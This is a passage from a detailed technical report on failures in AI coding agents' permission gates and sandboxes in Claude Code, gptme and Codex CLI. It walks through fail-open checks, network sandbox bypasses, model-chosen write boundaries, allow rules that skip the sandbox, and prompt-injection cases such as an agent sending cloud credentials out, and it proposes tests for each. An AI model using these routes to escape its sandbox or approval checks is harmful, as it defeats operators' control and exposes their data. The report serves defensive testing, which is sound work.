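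Anthropic may have fixed both tools and mentioned only one, or fixed the Bash limit without a note. It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that version 2.1.90 fixed the Bash limit. Operators who need to know can test their installed version.

### A permission error in gptme

A second example comes from gptme, an open-source coding agent. An editor such as Zed can connect to gptme and approve or refuse each tool call. *Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026), an account by a gptme developer, reports that when an approval request failed because of a timeout, a malformed reply or a dropped connection, gptme logged a warning and allowed the action. The same error handling appeared in three places in the code.

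Claude Code at least asked a question when it could not finish its check, but gptme ran the action. An editor crash partway through a session therefore left gptme with no approval step.

Changing three lines made gptme deny the action on any such error. The project already had a test for this situation, with a name ending in `exception_auto_allows`, but the developers had written it to treat the fault as correct behaviour. The test therefore passed, and rerunning the existing tests on each release would never have found the fault. Bob renamed the test to end in `exception_denies`.

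The one remaining exception is that gptme still runs every action without asking if nobody has configured a permission server. This keeps it usable without an editor, but losing a configuration file can have the same effect as the old fault.

### Five ways a check can fail to finish

Vendors have to choose a fallback for any check that might not finish. The cases below come from several parts of the agent program, so fixing one fallback doesn't fix the others.

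| Why the check does not finish | Known case | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Claude Code's 50-part cap | Apply deny rules to every part, or refuse the line |
| Timeout | gptme's permission request | Deny the action and report the timeout |
| Parse failure | Claude Code's PowerShell tool before 2.1.90 | Refuse any line that the gate can't compare with the deny rules |
| Crashed or faulty hook | Failed callbacks in Anthropic's Agent SDK | Block the action the hook was meant to check |
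| Missing component | Managed settings that do not load | Refuse to start |

Anthropic offers some of the fail-closed options as settings. Since version 2.1.92, an organisation can make Claude Code exit if it can't fetch fresh managed settings. Since November, developers who build on the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for writing agents, have been able to make a failed hook callback block the action, which otherwise runs. An operator has to know about these settings and turn them on, whereas OpenAI has changed Codex's sandboxes themselves to fail closed.

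The fallback for hooks has also gone wrong twice. A Claude Code hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. In version 2.1.90, Anthropic fixed a bug that kept this code from blocking correctly when the hook also printed JSON, a structured text format. Ishikawa lists another fix, in 2.1.214, for hooks whose JSON lacked the expected structure. A test that kept the exit code at 2 and varied the printed output (nothing, valid JSON, badly structured JSON, plain text) would have covered both cases.

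According to its documentation, Claude Code asks for approval before running shell commands it can't fully parse. Since version 2.1.214, it has also asked for approval for every command longer than 10,000 characters. Anthropic (2026) describes these checks as failing closed in its release digest for 20 to 24 July. That is true for allow rules, because these commands can't run without approval. For deny rules, a prompt is weaker than a refusal, and it is unclear from the documentation whether a deny rule can refuse a command that is too long to parse. The length limit also doesn't prevent a command from having many parts, since 51 subcommands averaging 190 characters fit within 10,000.

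Claude Code's file tools are stricter. If the program can't work out where a path leads, for example because its links form a loop, the read, edit and write tools refuse the operation. If the pattern in a file rule is malformed, a deny rule still protects the exact path as written, and an allow rule approves nothing.

### Testing at the limit and with a broken checker

Boundary-value testing means trying inputs just below, at and just above a limit, where programmers most often make mistakes. For the two limits known from Claude Code, that gives:

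| Limit | Below | At | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a compound command | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| Characters in a command | 9,999 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

The position of the denied command matters too, because a gate that ignored only the parts beyond the limit would still catch a denied command at the start of the line. Placing the command first, in the middle and last makes 18 decision tests, and the strict expectation is that the gate refuses the command in all of them. If a release returns "ask" above 10,000 characters, the operator learns how it handles a case the documentation leaves open and can decide whether to run the agent in `dontAsk` mode.

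These tests have to distinguish a prompt from a denial. An effect test that leaves the prompt unanswered would have passed on the faulty version, because the canary stays untouched while the program waits. The tester should therefore either record the decision itself or repeat the effect test in a disposable environment, answering yes to every prompt and checking that a denied command still does not run.

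Operators usually don't know what limits a closed program contains, and Adversa learned of this one only through a leak. Operators can search for limits by doubling the number of parts from 1 to 1,024, which takes 11 tests. If the gate denies the line at 32 parts and prompts the user at 64, five more tests, each halving the remaining range, find the exact number of parts at which the result changes. A later release may move the limit, so operators have to repeat the search as part of their routine checks.

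Fault injection covers the other rows. The tester breaks the checker and then attempts a denied action. Bob suggests killing the permission server while the agent is running and watching whether the agent stops. For gptme, a fuller version would test each of the three errors (timeout, malformed reply and dropped connection) in each of the three places that handled them, making nine tests. Each test needs a control in which the server works and a permitted action of the same kind succeeds. Otherwise an agent that has crashed completely would appear to pass.

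Vendors can make the boundary cases short enough to run on every code change by letting developers set the cap to 3 parts or the timeout to a few milliseconds in a test build. They can also check that every case has a test. safe-chains, a small program that checks shell commands, has an automated test that fails if any command it handles is missing from the test registry. An agent vendor could keep a similar register of every limit and error handler in the approval gate, so that an engineer who adds a cap to stop the interface freezing must also record what happens to deny rules when a command exceeds that cap.

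## The Claude Code network sandbox that read "allow nothing" as "allow everything"

When a permission rule fails, the sandbox is supposed to limit the damage. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, two faults in Claude Code's network sandbox let commands reach hosts that the operator had not permitted. One affected operators who permitted no hosts, and the other affected those who used wildcards in their lists of permitted hosts.

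### How a local proxy enforces a list of domains

The sandbox first removes a command's direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs the command in a separate network namespace with no connection to the machine's own network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the sandbox's proxy.

Suppose the operator permits `registry.npmjs.org` and the agent runs `npm install`:

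1. Claude Code has set environment variables with the proxy's address, so `npm` connects to the proxy and names the host it wants.
2. The proxy compares that name with the denied and allowed domains.
3. If the name passes, the proxy asks the resolver, the software that turns hostnames into numerical addresses, where the host is.
4. The proxy connects to that address and relays the data.

If the host isn't on the list, the developer usually gets a prompt. Since version 2.1.219, the `strictAllowlist` setting has made the proxy refuse the connection instead. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless the operator has turned on this setting or a similar one for managed settings. Programs that ignore the environment variables, such as most database drivers, can't connect at all.

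The network limit matters because the model can't be relied on to protect secrets. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could be relied on in that situation.

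Even a working allowlist controls only where traffic goes. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork, its agent for general office work, in which a planted file caused the agent to upload a user's documents to Anthropic's own servers under the attacker's account. Cowork needs to reach those servers, so the proxy correctly allowed the upload.

### The empty list

Anthropic announced the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* on 20 October 2025 and promised that a compromised Claude Code could not "phone home to an attacker's server". It built the sandbox on its own open-source library, sandbox-runtime. According to the library's documentation, an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access.

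The library instead restricted the network only if the list contained at least one allowed domain, so a command with an empty list kept the machine's ordinary connection. That check made sense for deciding whether to start the filtering proxy, which has nothing to do if no host is permitted, but the library also used it to decide whether to restrict the network at all.

| Allowed domains | Documented behaviour | Behaviour before library version 0.0.16 |
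|---|---|---|
| No network settings at all | All hosts reachable | All hosts reachable |
| Empty list | No host reachable | All hosts reachable |
| One or more domains | Only those reachable | Only those reachable |

The fix separated the two decisions. The library now restricts the network whenever the configuration contains network settings, and starts the proxy only if there are domains to allow.

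Removing domains from an allowlist should never let a command reach a host that it couldn't reach before. Testing this property would have exposed the mistake, because before the repair, an operator who deleted the only domain left on a list made every host reachable.

The fault is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-66479. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, it affected policies that "did not configure any allowed domains". That wording could include people who turned on the sandbox but never listed any domains. Whether they were exposed depends on what Claude Code passed to the library when there was no list.

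Other vendors differ on what an empty list means. In Blaxel's cloud sandboxes, a setting with the same name, `allowedDomains`, permits everything not explicitly forbidden when it is empty. E2B, another sandbox provider, treats an empty list differently from a missing one. When a customer filters by domain, E2B permits Google's public DNS server if the list of DNS servers is missing, but permits none if the list is empty. An operator therefore can't assume that a configuration will mean the same thing in another product.

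### Two readings of one hostname

The second fault was in the proxy's check. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, published it on 20 May 2026. The filter could match the host name in a command to an allowed host while the resolver looked up a different one, and the proxy then connected to the host the resolver had looked up.

The filter checks that the host it reads in a request is on the list, but the operator needs the host that the resolver looks up to be on it. The check is sound only if these two hosts are the same for every request that the filter accepts, including requests that no ordinary program would send. Symbolic links caused the same kind of mismatch in Claude Code's file rules. The usual remedy is to convert the name into one standard form, refuse names that can't be converted, and give that form to both the filter and the resolver.

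To exploit this, an attacker needed code running inside the sandbox. Guan suggested using prompt injection to get it there, and had already shown that planted GitHub comments could hijack several coding tools. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) lists cloud and GitHub credentials among the data that an attacker could then have sent out. The headline refers to a screenshot of Claude's response, which describes the fault as a real bypass. The screenshot is weak evidence because a model can be prompted to give many different assessments of its own product. Anthropic's decision to repair the fault is much better confirmation.

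Both flaws were in Anthropic's own code, and neither report attributes them to Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic draws the same lesson from its other products, writing that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". People have tried to break the operating-system tools for years, but a new proxy has had almost no such testing.

### Which version contained the second repair

| Date | Event |
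|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Anthropic releases the sandbox |
| 18 November | GitHub user bendrucker raises the first fault publicly |
| 21 November | Guan reports it to Anthropic separately |
| 24 November | Anthropic repairs the library in version 0.0.16 |
| 26 November | Claude Code 2.0.55 includes the repair |
| 4 December | CVE-2025-66479 appears |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic repairs the second fault in the library |
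| 31 March | Claude Code 2.1.88 includes the repair, according to Anthropic |
| 1 April | Anthropic releases 2.1.90, the first repaired version according to Guan |
| 3 April | Guan reports the second fault |
| 20 May | Guan publishes it |

Two people independently found the first fault within days of each other, but press accounts each credit only one of them. Lyons says Guan found and reported both faults, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* attributes the first to a different researcher. GitHub's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), the advisory for the library, thanks only bendrucker.

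Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the second fault before Guan reported it, and it closed his report as a duplicate. Guan told Lyons that he does not dispute the timeline. Even if he is right about 2.1.90, the fix was released two days before his report, so the disagreement over versions doesn't affect Anthropic's claim to have fixed the fault first.

This matters to anyone trying to work out whether a machine running 2.1.88 or 2.1.89 was exposed. The release notes don't settle it. Penligent, a security vendor's blog and a fairly weak source, found no clear mention of a network sandbox repair in the notes for 2.1.90. Anthropic's account is more specific, because it gives a dated public change to the library and the release that included it. Guan may not have tested 2.1.88 or 2.1.89. An operator can check by looking up which library version each of them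 contains.

### Who was told

Guan's main complaint is that Anthropic gave users too little notice of the security fixes. The changelog entry for Claude Code 2.0.55 mentioned a fix to the proxy's DNS resolution but no security fix. The CVE named sandbox-runtime, and when Guan asked for another for Claude Code, Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library". For the second fault, he found no CVE, advisory or changelog note. Anthropic replied that the fix was a public change to the library's code, which "Anyone can view".

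Anthropic's first reason is defensible, because a record attached to the faulty library reaches everyone who uses it, including developers who have built other products on it. But a company whose software inventory lists Claude Code but not its components would have found no match for that record. Guan pointed out that most Claude Code users don't know the library's name.

The argument also doesn't explain the second case. If the record belongs with the library, the library should have one for the second fault too. But GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* covers only the first fault, and as of July 2026 GitLab listed no record for the second. A public code change doesn't replace an advisory, because an operator would have to read every change to the library and recognise which ones fixed a vulnerability.

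Anthropic sometimes publishes sandbox advisories under Claude Code's own name. GitLab lists one from 2026 for an escape from the file restrictions, which involved the part of Claude Code outside the sandbox. That fits a policy of naming whichever component is at fault, but such a policy does little to help users find out whether the product they run was safe.

The first fault scored only 1.8 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale, which gave operators another reason to overlook it. The scoring details in OpenCVE's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) are based on an attacker who already has high privileges and on a low loss of confidentiality. Neither assumption fits a coding agent very well. The sandbox exists to contain commands that planted text may have influenced, and whoever planted the text needs no account on the machine. The loss of confidentiality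 depends on which files the command can read, and by default it can read nearly all of them.

Guan told Lyons that he could accept a vendor's decision not to issue a CVE, but that "the advisory is a must". He also argued that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because users with no sandbox know they have no boundary. Anthropic's figures support part of this argument. The company found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without prompting. Users who accepted fewer prompts had fewer chances to notice a suspicious command and, in the affected configurations, did not get the network limit.

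"Worse than none" is still too strong as a general verdict. The reported faults did not affect the file restrictions, so a sandboxed command couldn't overwrite files outside the permitted folders. And if the operator's list contained at least one domain, the proxy would have blocked an ordinary attempt to contact an unlisted host, like the one in Anthropic's February exercise.

Guan advises anyone who ran Claude Code with a wildcard list on a machine holding credentials to treat the whole period as a possible leak. SecurityWeek reports no actual theft. The advice is reasonable because replacing credentials that an agent could read is easier than proving that nobody took them, but users could follow it only if they heard about the fault. Some may have first heard about it from ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team, whose notice *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability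 That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) came out the day after Guan's publication.

### What a connection test would have caught

In the simplest effect test, the agent tries to connect to a host that the list doesn't permit. With an empty list, the connection succeeded on Claude Code 2.0.54 and failed on 2.0.55. Anyone who had run this test on the day Anthropic released the sandbox would have found the first fault in a few seconds, without reading any code.

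Operators have to test the sandbox with their own configuration. tomioka, a developer writing on the Japanese site Zenn, tried the network sandbox in version 2.0.31, which falls within the affected period. Connecting to an unlisted host triggered a prompt, as documented, because tomioka's settings already contained some domains and the library had therefore turned the restriction on. The result was correct for that machine, but an operator with an empty list could have wrongly concluded from it that their own sandbox was restricting access.

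| Allowed list | Fault that affected it, by Guan's account | Connection to an ordinary unlisted host |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | First, until 26 November 2025 | Succeeds, so the test finds the fault |
| Exact hostnames only | Neither | Blocked |
| At least one wildcard | Second, until 31 March or 1 April 2026 | Blocked, so the test misses the fault |

The last row passes because the filter and the resolver interpret ordinary hostnames the same way, so testing more unlisted hosts with normal names wouldn't reveal the second fault. To find it, a tester has to compare how the filter and the resolver interpret the same name. The proxy runs in a test environment with a resolver that records every lookup, and a program sends the proxy many generated names, including malformed ones. The test fails if the resolver receives a name that the list does not permit. The tester doesn't need to know in advance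 which names expose the fault. This is a small case of differential testing, with the filter and the resolver as the two systems.

A machine with no working network would pass even this simple test, so the tester should also check that a connection to a permitted host succeeds. The tester should try connecting both through the proxy and directly, because the first fault left the direct route open. Turning on `strictAllowlist` ensures that the result is a refusal and not an unanswered prompt. Operators who normally run the agent without that setting need a second run in their usual permission mode, since `bypassPermissions` would let the host through by design.

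By Guan's account, both faults were present from the sandbox's first release, so neither was a regression. Comparing each release with the one before would have shown no change until Anthropic fixed the empty-list fault. An operator who ran the empty-list test on each release would have seen the result change at 2.0.55 and learned, without relying on the changelog, that every earlier release had allowed all network access when the list was empty.

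### A release every 1.3 days

Anthropic published about 130 releases of Claude Code in the 163 days between the sandbox's launch on 20 October and the second repair on 1 April. That is roughly one release every 1.3 days, or slightly more than one per weekday.

Nobody can check that many releases by hand for long. If one engineer needed half a day for each, the 130 releases would take 65 working days, or more than half of that person's time. An organisation that tested one release every two weeks would cover about 12 of the 130. Blocking the others would be safer than running them untested, but developers might then wait up to two weeks for a fix they hadn't been told was urgent.

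The pace of releases has not slowed. By October 2026, Anthropic's documentation referred to Claude Code 2.1.285, which is 195 version numbers after 2.1.90, released on 1 April, or about one a day. Anthropic may have skipped some numbers, so there may have been fewer releases.

A script can easily test every release. Testing an empty list requires one unlisted host, while testing a list of exact names and a list with a wildcard requires one permitted host and one unlisted host for each. Trying each of these five hosts both through the proxy and directly takes ten connections. At ten seconds per connection, the test takes under two minutes per release, and testing all 130 releases would have taken about 3.6 hours of machine time on one operating system.

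Operators can save more time by testing the thousands of generated hostnames on sandbox-runtime alone, since it can wrap any program and needs no model. But this can't replace a test of the installed agent. Claude Code received the first fix two days after the library and, by Anthropic's dates, the second four days after it. During those days, a test of the newest library would have passed while the copy inside Claude Code was still faulty.

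## Codex CLI: how rules and sandbox interact, and how both changed between releases

The faults in Claude Code's network sandbox did not break its permission rules, because the two mostly operate independently. But in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, a rule that allows a command also exempts it from the sandbox. Operators therefore have to test rules and sandbox together, but Codex's built-in tests cover only the rules.

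### Tests inside the rule file

Codex loads its command rules at startup from files ending in `.rules`, and a rule's author can write tests next to the rule. This one lets the agent look at pull requests (proposed code changes) through `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern   = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision  = "allow",
    match     = ["gh pr view 7888", "gh pr list"],
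    not_match = ["gh pr merge 7888",
                 "gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
)
```

The pattern gives the words a command must begin with, and the inner brackets mean the third word can be either `view` or `list`. When Codex loads the file, it checks that the rule matches every command under `match` and none under `not_match`.

If a colleague later shortens the pattern to `["gh", "pr"]`, the rule would also allow merging, but `gh pr merge 7888` is listed under `not_match`, so the check fails before the rule takes effect. The last example, from OpenAI's documentation, shows a known gap in which the rule doesn't match if an option comes before `view`. In an allow rule, this gap leads to at most an extra prompt for the developer, but in a `forbidden` rule it would let through a command that the author meant to block.

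The examples test whether a rule matches, but not its decision. If someone changes `prompt` to `allow`, every example still passes. Deleting the `decision` line has the same effect, because `allow` is the default.

A separate command tests the decision:

```shell
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  -- gh pr view 7888
```

Codex prints JSON containing the strictest decision and the rules that matched. With the rule above, the decision should be `allow`. An operator can keep a list of a few hundred commands with their expected decisions and check them against each new version before developers get it.

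The tester has to name every rule file that a real session would load. Codex combines rules from the user's folder, the organisation's configuration and the project, if the user has trusted it. It also writes a rule to the user's file whenever a developer adds a command to the allow list in the terminal interface, so two developers on the same version can get different decisions.

This is only a decision test, and none of the faults described below would have changed its output.

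### The 2025 fault: a boundary that the model supplied

Codex's sandbox normally lets commands write only inside the workspace, which should be the folder where the user started the session. When the model proposes a shell command, its tool call can name a working directory to run it in. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that directory as the writable folder instead.

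If a user started Codex in `~/app` and the model named `~/documents`, the sandbox could allow writes to `~/documents`. The model was choosing the boundary meant to confine it, which breaks Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamperproof. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes the result as arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission. The block on network access still worked.

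OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Codex now resolves the path and bases the sandbox boundary on where the user started the session. Codex's editor extension needed a separate update to version 0.4.12, so a team that updated only the command-line program remained exposed in its editors.

CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory, lists 0.2.0 as the version that introduced the fault, whereas the Claude Code advisories on symbolic links list only the version with the fix. None of these records describes how earlier versions set the boundary, so they don't show whether the Codex fault was a regression.

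The fault scored 8.6 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 scale, against 1.8 for Claude Code's empty-list fault. The scores reflect different assumptions as well as different faults. The Codex score is based on an attacker with low privileges and a high loss of confidentiality, the reverse of the Claude Code score.

A tester who ran every command from the project folder would have missed this fault, because the correct boundary and the wrong one were then the same folder. The test has to keep the session fixed and vary the directory in the tool call:

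- the project folder
- a subfolder
- the parent folder
- an unrelated folder
- a link that leads outside the project

In each case, the command tries to change a canary outside the project, and the sandbox should block it. A small program that returns prepared tool calls can replace the model, so that the test doesn't depend on which directory a real model chooses. The same method can check more broadly that nothing in a tool call adds a folder to those that commands can write to.

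### What changed in August 2026

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a post by Vaughan on a blog about Codex, reports that OpenAI made Codex stricter by removing the `untrusted` approval policy, removing the `--full-auto` flag, and making the Linux and Windows sandboxes fail closed. The evidence that the policy was removed is good. The evidence conflicts on which version removed the flag, and the evidence for the sandbox change is poor.

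Under the `untrusted` approval policy, Codex ran known read-only commands without asking and asked for approval before running anything that could change the system. OpenAI removed the policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, quotes OpenAI's description of the code change and reports tests of old settings on version 0.149.1. Codex refused to start a session and printed an error naming the setting, whether the old value was in the main configuration file, a profile or an inline override. Scripts that passed the value as a flag failed when Codex read its arguments. The diagnostic command `codex doctor` reported only that it couldn't load the configuration.

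A leftover setting therefore fails closed, but the obvious fix can weaken the operator's protection. The error message includes an instruction to remove the setting. Crosley recommends changing it to `on-request`, which lets commands run inside the sandbox without approval. In a writable workspace, developers who used to approve each change would no longer see those prompts. They can write `prompt` rules for particular commands, but these cover only the commands they think of, whereas under `untrusted` Codex asked about every command outside a list of safe ones. For such workspaces, `on-request` is worse than `untrusted` by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard of fail-safe defaults.

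In the same change, OpenAI made Codex stricter in projects that the user has marked as untrusted, where it now asks before every command unless a rule allows it. The marker is a separate setting, `trust_level`, which also takes the value `untrusted`, so an operator who replaces that word everywhere will break a setting that still works.

On 25 August, five days after the removal, OpenAI's page on approvals still used `untrusted` in its examples. Crosley did not test what happens when a conversation saved under `untrusted` is resumed in the new version.

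The `--full-auto` flag let scripts run Codex with a writable workspace and no prompts. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) announced the flag's removal on 7 August, but Vaughan's later post places the final removal in a test version of 0.152.0. Passing the flag to the installed version shows whether that version still accepts it. Vaughan's suggested replacement also needs checking, because it uses an approval flag that Crosley found `codex exec` rejects in 0.149.1.

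The third reported change matters most for this comparison. According to Vaughan, before version 0.150.0 the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to any path whose permissions they could not determine, and since then they have blocked such access. His source is a guide by Crosley, not OpenAI. Vaughan's own account of that release, *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), cites OpenAI's release notes and describes two security fixes, but not this one. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026), a third-party list of changes, doesn't mention it either.

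OpenAI did make a narrower change of this kind earlier. When it first prepared the code for configurable read limits, it made Codex refuse such a limit on platforms that could not enforce it, instead of granting wider access. Vaughan's report may be a distorted account of that work, or OpenAI may have made the August change without announcing it. His post also wrongly describes Codex's rules as "first match wins", while OpenAI documents that the strictest match wins. The fail-closed claim for 0.150.0 is therefore unconfirmed. An operator who depends on it can test it by denying access to a canary file on a network drive, one of the cases Vaughan mentions, and having a sandboxed command try to read the file.

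Tech Dev Notes also lists the removal of the environment variable `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED` in 0.150.0. Programs normally ignore environment variables they don't recognise, so a script that still uses this one may get no error, unlike a configuration that names `untrusted`.

### Limits that disappeared partway through a session

Vaughan describes two security fixes in 0.150.0, and one is well supported because he quotes OpenAI's wording. Before that fix, Codex could drop an operator's rules against reading certain files when the user changed permission mode during a session. The same release let users assign a keyboard shortcut for changing modes, which would have made the fault easier to trigger if it had remained.

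OpenAI has fixed several faults of this type. The last two in the table come from Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notes.

| Event in the session | What Codex lost | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming or copying a conversation | The active permission profile | 0.149.0, 20 August |
| Changing permission mode | Rules against reading files | 0.150.0, 26 August |
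| Resuming or copying a conversation | Approval and permission settings the user had acknowledged | 0.166.0, 29 October |
| Updating permissions, or starting a child conversation | Existing sandbox restrictions | 0.170.0, 18 November |

The October fix concerns the same event as the first August fix. OpenAI doesn't explain in its notes whether the August fix was incomplete or a later release undid it.

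A test that starts a fresh session, tries a forbidden action and exits would pass in all four cases. The tester has to set the limit, trigger the event and then attempt the action. Five events (resuming, copying, changing mode, updating permissions and starting a child conversation) combined with three limits (reading, writing and network access) make 15 effect tests. Each test also needs an attempt before the event to show that the limit was working.

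Release notes are a poor guide to when these tests are needed. Releasebot lists nine releases of the command-line program from 27 October to 18 November, and the notes for two of them, 0.167.1 and 0.169.1, describe no changes. It is simpler to run all 15 tests on every release.

### The November finding: allow rules remove the sandbox

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study from Fudan University, compares what coding agents permit with what the shell then does. It tested Codex CLI version 0.171.0 with 55 commands built from ordinary inspection tools, such as those that search, sort or compare text. In each command, the arguments made the tool do something a read-only policy forbids, such as writing a file or starting another program.

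When Li ran the commands in Codex's read-only sandbox, none of the 55 changed any of the monitored files. Li then considered the same sandbox setting with allow rules for common inspection tools, which a developer might add to avoid prompts. Codex's gate allowed 39 of the 55 commands, and Codex runs allowed commands without the sandbox. Two other sets of test commands showed the same pattern:

| Test commands | Total | Changed files in the sandbox alone | Exposed once allow rules were added |
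|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection tools with side effects | 55 | 0 | 39 |
| Changes to project files and Git data | 28 | 0 | 15 |
| Examples from published security advisories | 33 | 0 | 7 |

The last two columns measure different things. Li obtained the zeros by running the commands and checking for lasting file changes, so a command that only started another program would not be counted. The last column combines the gate's decisions with the finding that an allowed command skips the sandbox.

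Live tests support that combination. Li had two models each run five such commands through an unmodified copy of Codex in read-only mode. All ten runs had the forbidden effect, and monitoring showed that Codex never started bubblewrap. In one case, an allowed tool started a program that the rules explicitly forbade. Four control tests with each model gave the expected results, so Codex did enforce its limits in other cases.

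Codex compares only the opening words of a command with the rule, so allowing a tool also allows anything it can do through its remaining arguments. The sandbox would have contained the effects, since it blocked the file changes in all 55 cases. Removing the sandbox for allowed commands takes away that protection from commands whose remaining arguments were never checked. `codex execpolicy check` would return `allow` for these commands, which is correct under the rules, so the operator would get no warning.

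### Defect or documented meaning?

OpenAI defines `allow` as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting", and its page on rules introduces them as a way to control which commands can leave the sandbox. Crosley quoted the same definition in August, so OpenAI did not add it in response to Li. On this evidence, Codex behaved as documented, and nothing suggests a regression.

The exemption also has a good reason, because a developer who approves a command that needs the network expects it to work. Without the exemption, the `gh` rule above would be of little use, since `gh` has to contact GitHub and the sandbox blocks network access by default.

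But OpenAI describes the sandbox differently elsewhere. In an article about its Windows sandbox, OpenAI wrote that "Every Codex command is sandboxed from the start". Its full documentation, *Codex*, describes the sandbox as the limit on what the agent can touch and the approval policy as the control on when it must ask. A reader of both would reasonably expect the sandbox to stay in place when Codex skips a prompt. Even Crosley, who quotes the exact definition of `allow`, recommends the read-only sandbox as the option that "blocks mutation outright".

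The dispute depends on what "read-only" covers. When a rule allows a command, Codex applies only the rules and ignores the sandbox mode, so read-only mode is a default for commands without an allow rule. Its name suggests a limit on the whole session, and an operator who configures both rules and a sandbox mode probably expects Codex to permit only what both allow. Codex applies the strictest decision when two rules conflict, but it applies the more permissive setting when a rule conflicts with the sandbox mode.

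The meaning of `allow` is therefore documented, and an operator who relied on a different meaning misread the rules page. It is still a design fault that a rule saved months earlier can, without warning, cancel the read-only mode a user explicitly chose when starting Codex. Codex also has no decision that means "don't ask, but keep the sandbox", which is what most people want for inspection tools. OpenAI could add one, or print a warning when a read-only session loads allow rules. Li would go further and never let an approval relax the sandbox, but commands that need the network would then need another way to get access.

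Li reported the behaviour to OpenAI on 22 November 2026, with a 90-day disclosure period that ends on 20 February 2027. Until OpenAI changes it, operators can keep allow rules for commands that must leave the sandbox and delete those for inspection tools. In a writable workspace under `on-request`, deleting them adds no prompts, because Codex already runs sandboxed commands without asking. In read-only mode, deleting them brings back prompts. An operator who can't accept those prompts can run all of Codex in a container that mounts the project as read-only, since Codex's rules don't affect the container's limits.

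To catch this kind of fault, an effect test has to run in read-only mode with the operator's real rule files, including the rules Codex saved for each developer, and have an allowed tool try to write to the canary. Testing either setting alone would miss the fault, because the canary stays unchanged in read-only mode without rules, and a changed canary is expected when there are rules but no sandbox.

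### Does Duke's observation still stand?

Duke University warned in April 2026 that Codex ignored configured read limits, but it did not publish its test, so several explanations are possible. The limits may not have worked in that version, since OpenAI's engineers had first added them to the code while full read access was still the default. Codex may have dropped the limits during a session, which could happen before version 0.150.0. Or the commands used to read the files may have matched allow rules and run outside the sandbox.

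OpenAI has changed this part of Codex considerably since then. The August fix implies that rules against reading worked at least until the user changed mode, and OpenAI also updated its documentation on permission profiles and file rules with 0.170.0. Duke's statement that users cannot prevent reading is therefore probably out of date as a general claim. But no one appears to have published a repeat of the test, and Li's study doesn't settle this because it looked for file changes and excluded the reading of files outside the project.

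Operators can repeat this test in a few minutes. They place a canary file outside the project, deny access to it, and have the agent try to read it twice, first with a command that no rule mentions and then with one that an allow rule covers. If only the second attempt succeeds, the read limit works, but the allow rule removed it for that command. If both succeed, Duke's warning still applies to that version and configuration.

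## When the sandbox holds but a trusted program outside it acts on the agent's files

When a Codex rule allows a command, Codex runs it without the sandbox. Protection can also fail while the sandbox is on and working correctly, because it confines only the processes started inside it. The developer's editor, extensions, Git tools and background services run outside it, usually with the developer's full privileges. If the agent writes a project file that one of these programs treats as instructions, the program executes them without the sandbox's restrictions.

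In July 2026 the security company Pillar published a series of articles on this problem. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven issues in Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and two code editors with built-in agents (Cursor and Google's Antigravity).

### A permitted file that another program runs

Python projects often contain their own copy of Python. Cursor comes with a Microsoft extension that looks for these copies and runs each one to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that a sandboxed agent could replace the project's copy because the file was inside the workspace. The extension ran the replacement outside the sandbox with the developer's privileges, so the replacement could change any file the developer could.

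The agent wrote only where it was allowed to, and the extension behaved as usual. The extension's design relied on a person having set up the project's files, which is no longer a safe assumption when an agent can write them.

Four of the seven issues follow this pattern, and they are the first four in the table.

| Product | What happened outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension ran a program the agent had replaced | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
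| Cursor | The Git integration followed repository settings the agent had written | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The hook engine ran a command from a project settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task from project configuration | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop did work that the sandbox would have blocked | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 only |
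| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox left open ran code | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Codex | A Git command that the gate treated as safe had other effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

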